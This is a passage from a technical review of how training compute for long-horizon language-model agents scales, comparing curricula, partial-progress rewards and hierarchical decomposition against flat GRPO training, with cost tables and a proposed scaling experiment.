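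A curriculum can also use more compute than a better dataset would. In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed but used more short chains and fewer long ones. A moderate shift produced similar accuracy but required more training tokens. The extra compute makes sense when long examples are hard to obtain.

Xu and colleagues tried a similar curriculum with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its benchmark average was 34.4% after training on one- and two-part problems and 36.4% after adding three-part problems, compared with 28.1% for ordinary GRPO. Part of the reason is that the model stops learning from problems it solves in every attempt. During ordinary training, the share of such problems rose to about 75%, leaving only about 3,000 of the 12,000 to learn from.

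### How the cost grows with the horizon

Fu and colleagues compare outcome rewards with rewards for intermediate results at several horizons. Their theory covers n intermediate results, each reached with probability p once its prerequisites are in place. For a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the number of attempts per update grows as follows:

- **Final result only:** in proportion to 1/pⁿ.
- **One score for the share of results reached:** in proportion to n, under extra assumptions.
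- **Separate credit for each turn:** at most in proportion to (log n)², under extra assumptions.

A single score for partial progress is therefore enough to remove the exponential growth, and turn-level credit reduces the training compute further. In an experiment with number puzzles, the advantage of turn-level credit over outcome rewards grew exponentially as the researchers added puzzles to the task.

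They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic mathematics problems. The table gives success rates on problems of three lengths after 400 million training tokens.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial progress, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Partial progress, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

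At length 8, the outcome reward did slightly better than segment-level credit and needed no judge. At length 24, segment-level credit did better, although the model still failed most problems. Each version had the same budget of training tokens, which presumably excludes the tokens used by the Gemini model that judged partial progress. All versions trained one model on complete attempts, so the table compares rewards and does not show how separate training compares with whole-task training.

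*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis. If a long problem divides into blocks that look like short problems, a curriculum requires the starting model to sometimes solve a block, while direct training requires it to sometimes solve the full problem, which can be exponentially rarer. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves for a simplified transformer that outcome rewards can teach short combinations, but that the gradient becomes almost zero beyond a certain length.

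In practice, the compute needed for whole-task training doesn't always grow exponentially as tasks get longer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that the number of updates needed to reach 90% accuracy on synthetic logic problems grew as a power of the proof's depth. The exponent rose from 1.05 to 2.60 as the logic became more expressive, so doubling the depth took about 2 to 6 times as many updates. Each update may also take more compute on deeper problems, so total compute could grow faster than the number of updates. The training mixture had a large effect, and a well-designed curriculum made training more efficient.

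### A cost ledger

A builder has to count much more than the attempts at each stage. Zhang estimates the cost of one attempt with several subagents as

Σᵢ (Lᵢ · c_token + Tᵢ · c_tool) + C_orchestrator

where Lᵢ and Tᵢ are the tokens and tool calls that subagent i uses, and the two c terms are the cost of each. GRPO then multiplies the total by the number of attempts in a group. If an orchestrator uses 20,000 tokens and four subagents use 40,000 each, one attempt uses 180,000 tokens and a group of eight uses 1.44 million. With frozen subagents, training updates the model on only the orchestrator's 11% of those tokens, but the builder still pays to generate the rest.

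The next table compares two invented compute budgets for training the database agent. The whole job takes 200 turns, and each of its four stages takes 50. The table counts turns of the agent being trained and converts all other compute to the same unit.

| Cost | Whole task from the start | Separate stages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-task attempts | 60,000 × 200 = 12 million | – |
| Stage attempts | – | 4 × 20,000 × 50 = 4 million |
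| Judges, at 10 turns per stage attempt | – | 0.8 million |
| Producing starting states | – | 0.4 million |
| Final whole-task training | – | 10,000 × 200 = 2 million |
| **Total** | **12 million** | **7.2 million** |

Separate training uses two thirds less compute if only the stage attempts are counted, but 40% less when everything is included. If the stages combined badly and the agent needed more than 34,000 whole-task attempts at the end, separate training would use more compute than training on the whole task from the start. The builder should also record the time the engineer spends writing checks and preparing saved machines. That time is easier to justify if many later jobs use the same checks.

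Shorter contexts also save compute. If each turn adds 500 tokens and the agent rereads its full history every time, it reads about 10 million tokens over a 200-turn job. Splitting the job into four 50-turn stages with fresh contexts reduces this to about 2.6 million. Most systems avoid much of this rereading by storing the model's earlier calculations, so the real saving is smaller. Zhen and colleagues found that their hierarchical agent used a roughly constant number of tokens per step, while an ordinary agent's use kept growing. But the model had to process new prompts when it switched roles, and the progress notes usually took more tokens than the actions.

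### What the published savings measure

Latency is how long a user or builder waits, total compute is all the work the processors do, and sample count is the number of attempts or updates used for learning. A method can improve one and worsen another. For example, five subagents working in parallel may halve latency but double total compute.

| Work | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
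| *Kimi K2.5* | Up to 4.5 times faster | Latency when using the trained swarm |
| Peng and colleagues | 2.5 to 2.8 times fewer updates | Sample count on one household benchmark |
| Motwani and colleagues | Exponential growth becomes polynomial | Sample count in a simplified model |
| Fu and colleagues | Higher success after 400 million tokens | Training tokens |
| Zhen and colleagues | Nearly constant tokens per step | Context use within an attempt |

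The Kimi figure doesn't measure training compute, and critical steps also measure only waiting time. HiPER's figure is about training, but each of its updates takes more compute than a GRPO update because it also trains a critic. If the critic took a quarter of each update's compute, the 2.8-fold saving would fall to about 2.1-fold, before counting the extra text for subgoals. Hardware differences can also distort comparisons, as with M-GRPO's unequal GPU counts.

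Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, come closer to a fair comparison for agents. Their model grades each of its attempts on several competencies, such as navigation, and divides the reward among them. It then retries some of its worst attempts. Each group has six attempts and up to three retries, to match the token budget of ten ordinary GRPO attempts. On ScienceWorld, the text simulation of school science, the method scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO, and each training step took 10.9% less time. The gains on two research and question-answering tasks were too small to distinguish from noise. Terzolo and colleagues attribute the time saving to the length of ScienceWorld attempts, which makes the fixed overhead of grading relatively small. The method also trains on successful retries and uses a single model throughout, so the result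 doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task.

Flat training has come to need less compute as well. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts training a research agent with a small limit on tool-use turns and raises it to 75 as the agent improves. Starting with the larger limit brought little early benefit. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) also adjusts the limit during training. It used 25% fewer tokens per update than GRPO midway through training, and later 11% fewer than the baseline that used the most. It also had the best scores on both of its benchmarks. Neither method needs subtasks, so a hierarchy should have to beat methods like these, not just GRPO at a fixed horizon.

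### A constant saving or slower growth

Decomposition might reduce training compute by a constant factor, or it might make compute grow more slowly with the horizon, in which case it becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. A builder has to compare methods at several horizons to tell which is happening. For example, a hierarchy that needs a third of the compute at 20, 40 and 80 turns offers a constant saving, while one that needs 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27 of the compute at those horizons has slower growth.

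There is good evidence that training compute grows more slowly with task length under curricula or rewards for partial progress than under outcome rewards on full-length tasks. This evidence comes from proofs under simplifying assumptions and experiments on synthetic problems. Most published speed-ups for hierarchical language-model agents were each measured at a single task length, so they support at most a constant saving. No published scaling curve appears to compare hierarchical and flat agents at equal total compute.

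A builder could produce a small one using database moves with 5, 10, 20 and 40 callers. At each size, the builder would train one agent on whole jobs with a gradually rising turn limit and another on separate stages, then whole jobs. Each would train until it completed half of a held-out set, and the builder would record every item in the ledger. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether the difference between the two methods exceeds the usual variation between runs.
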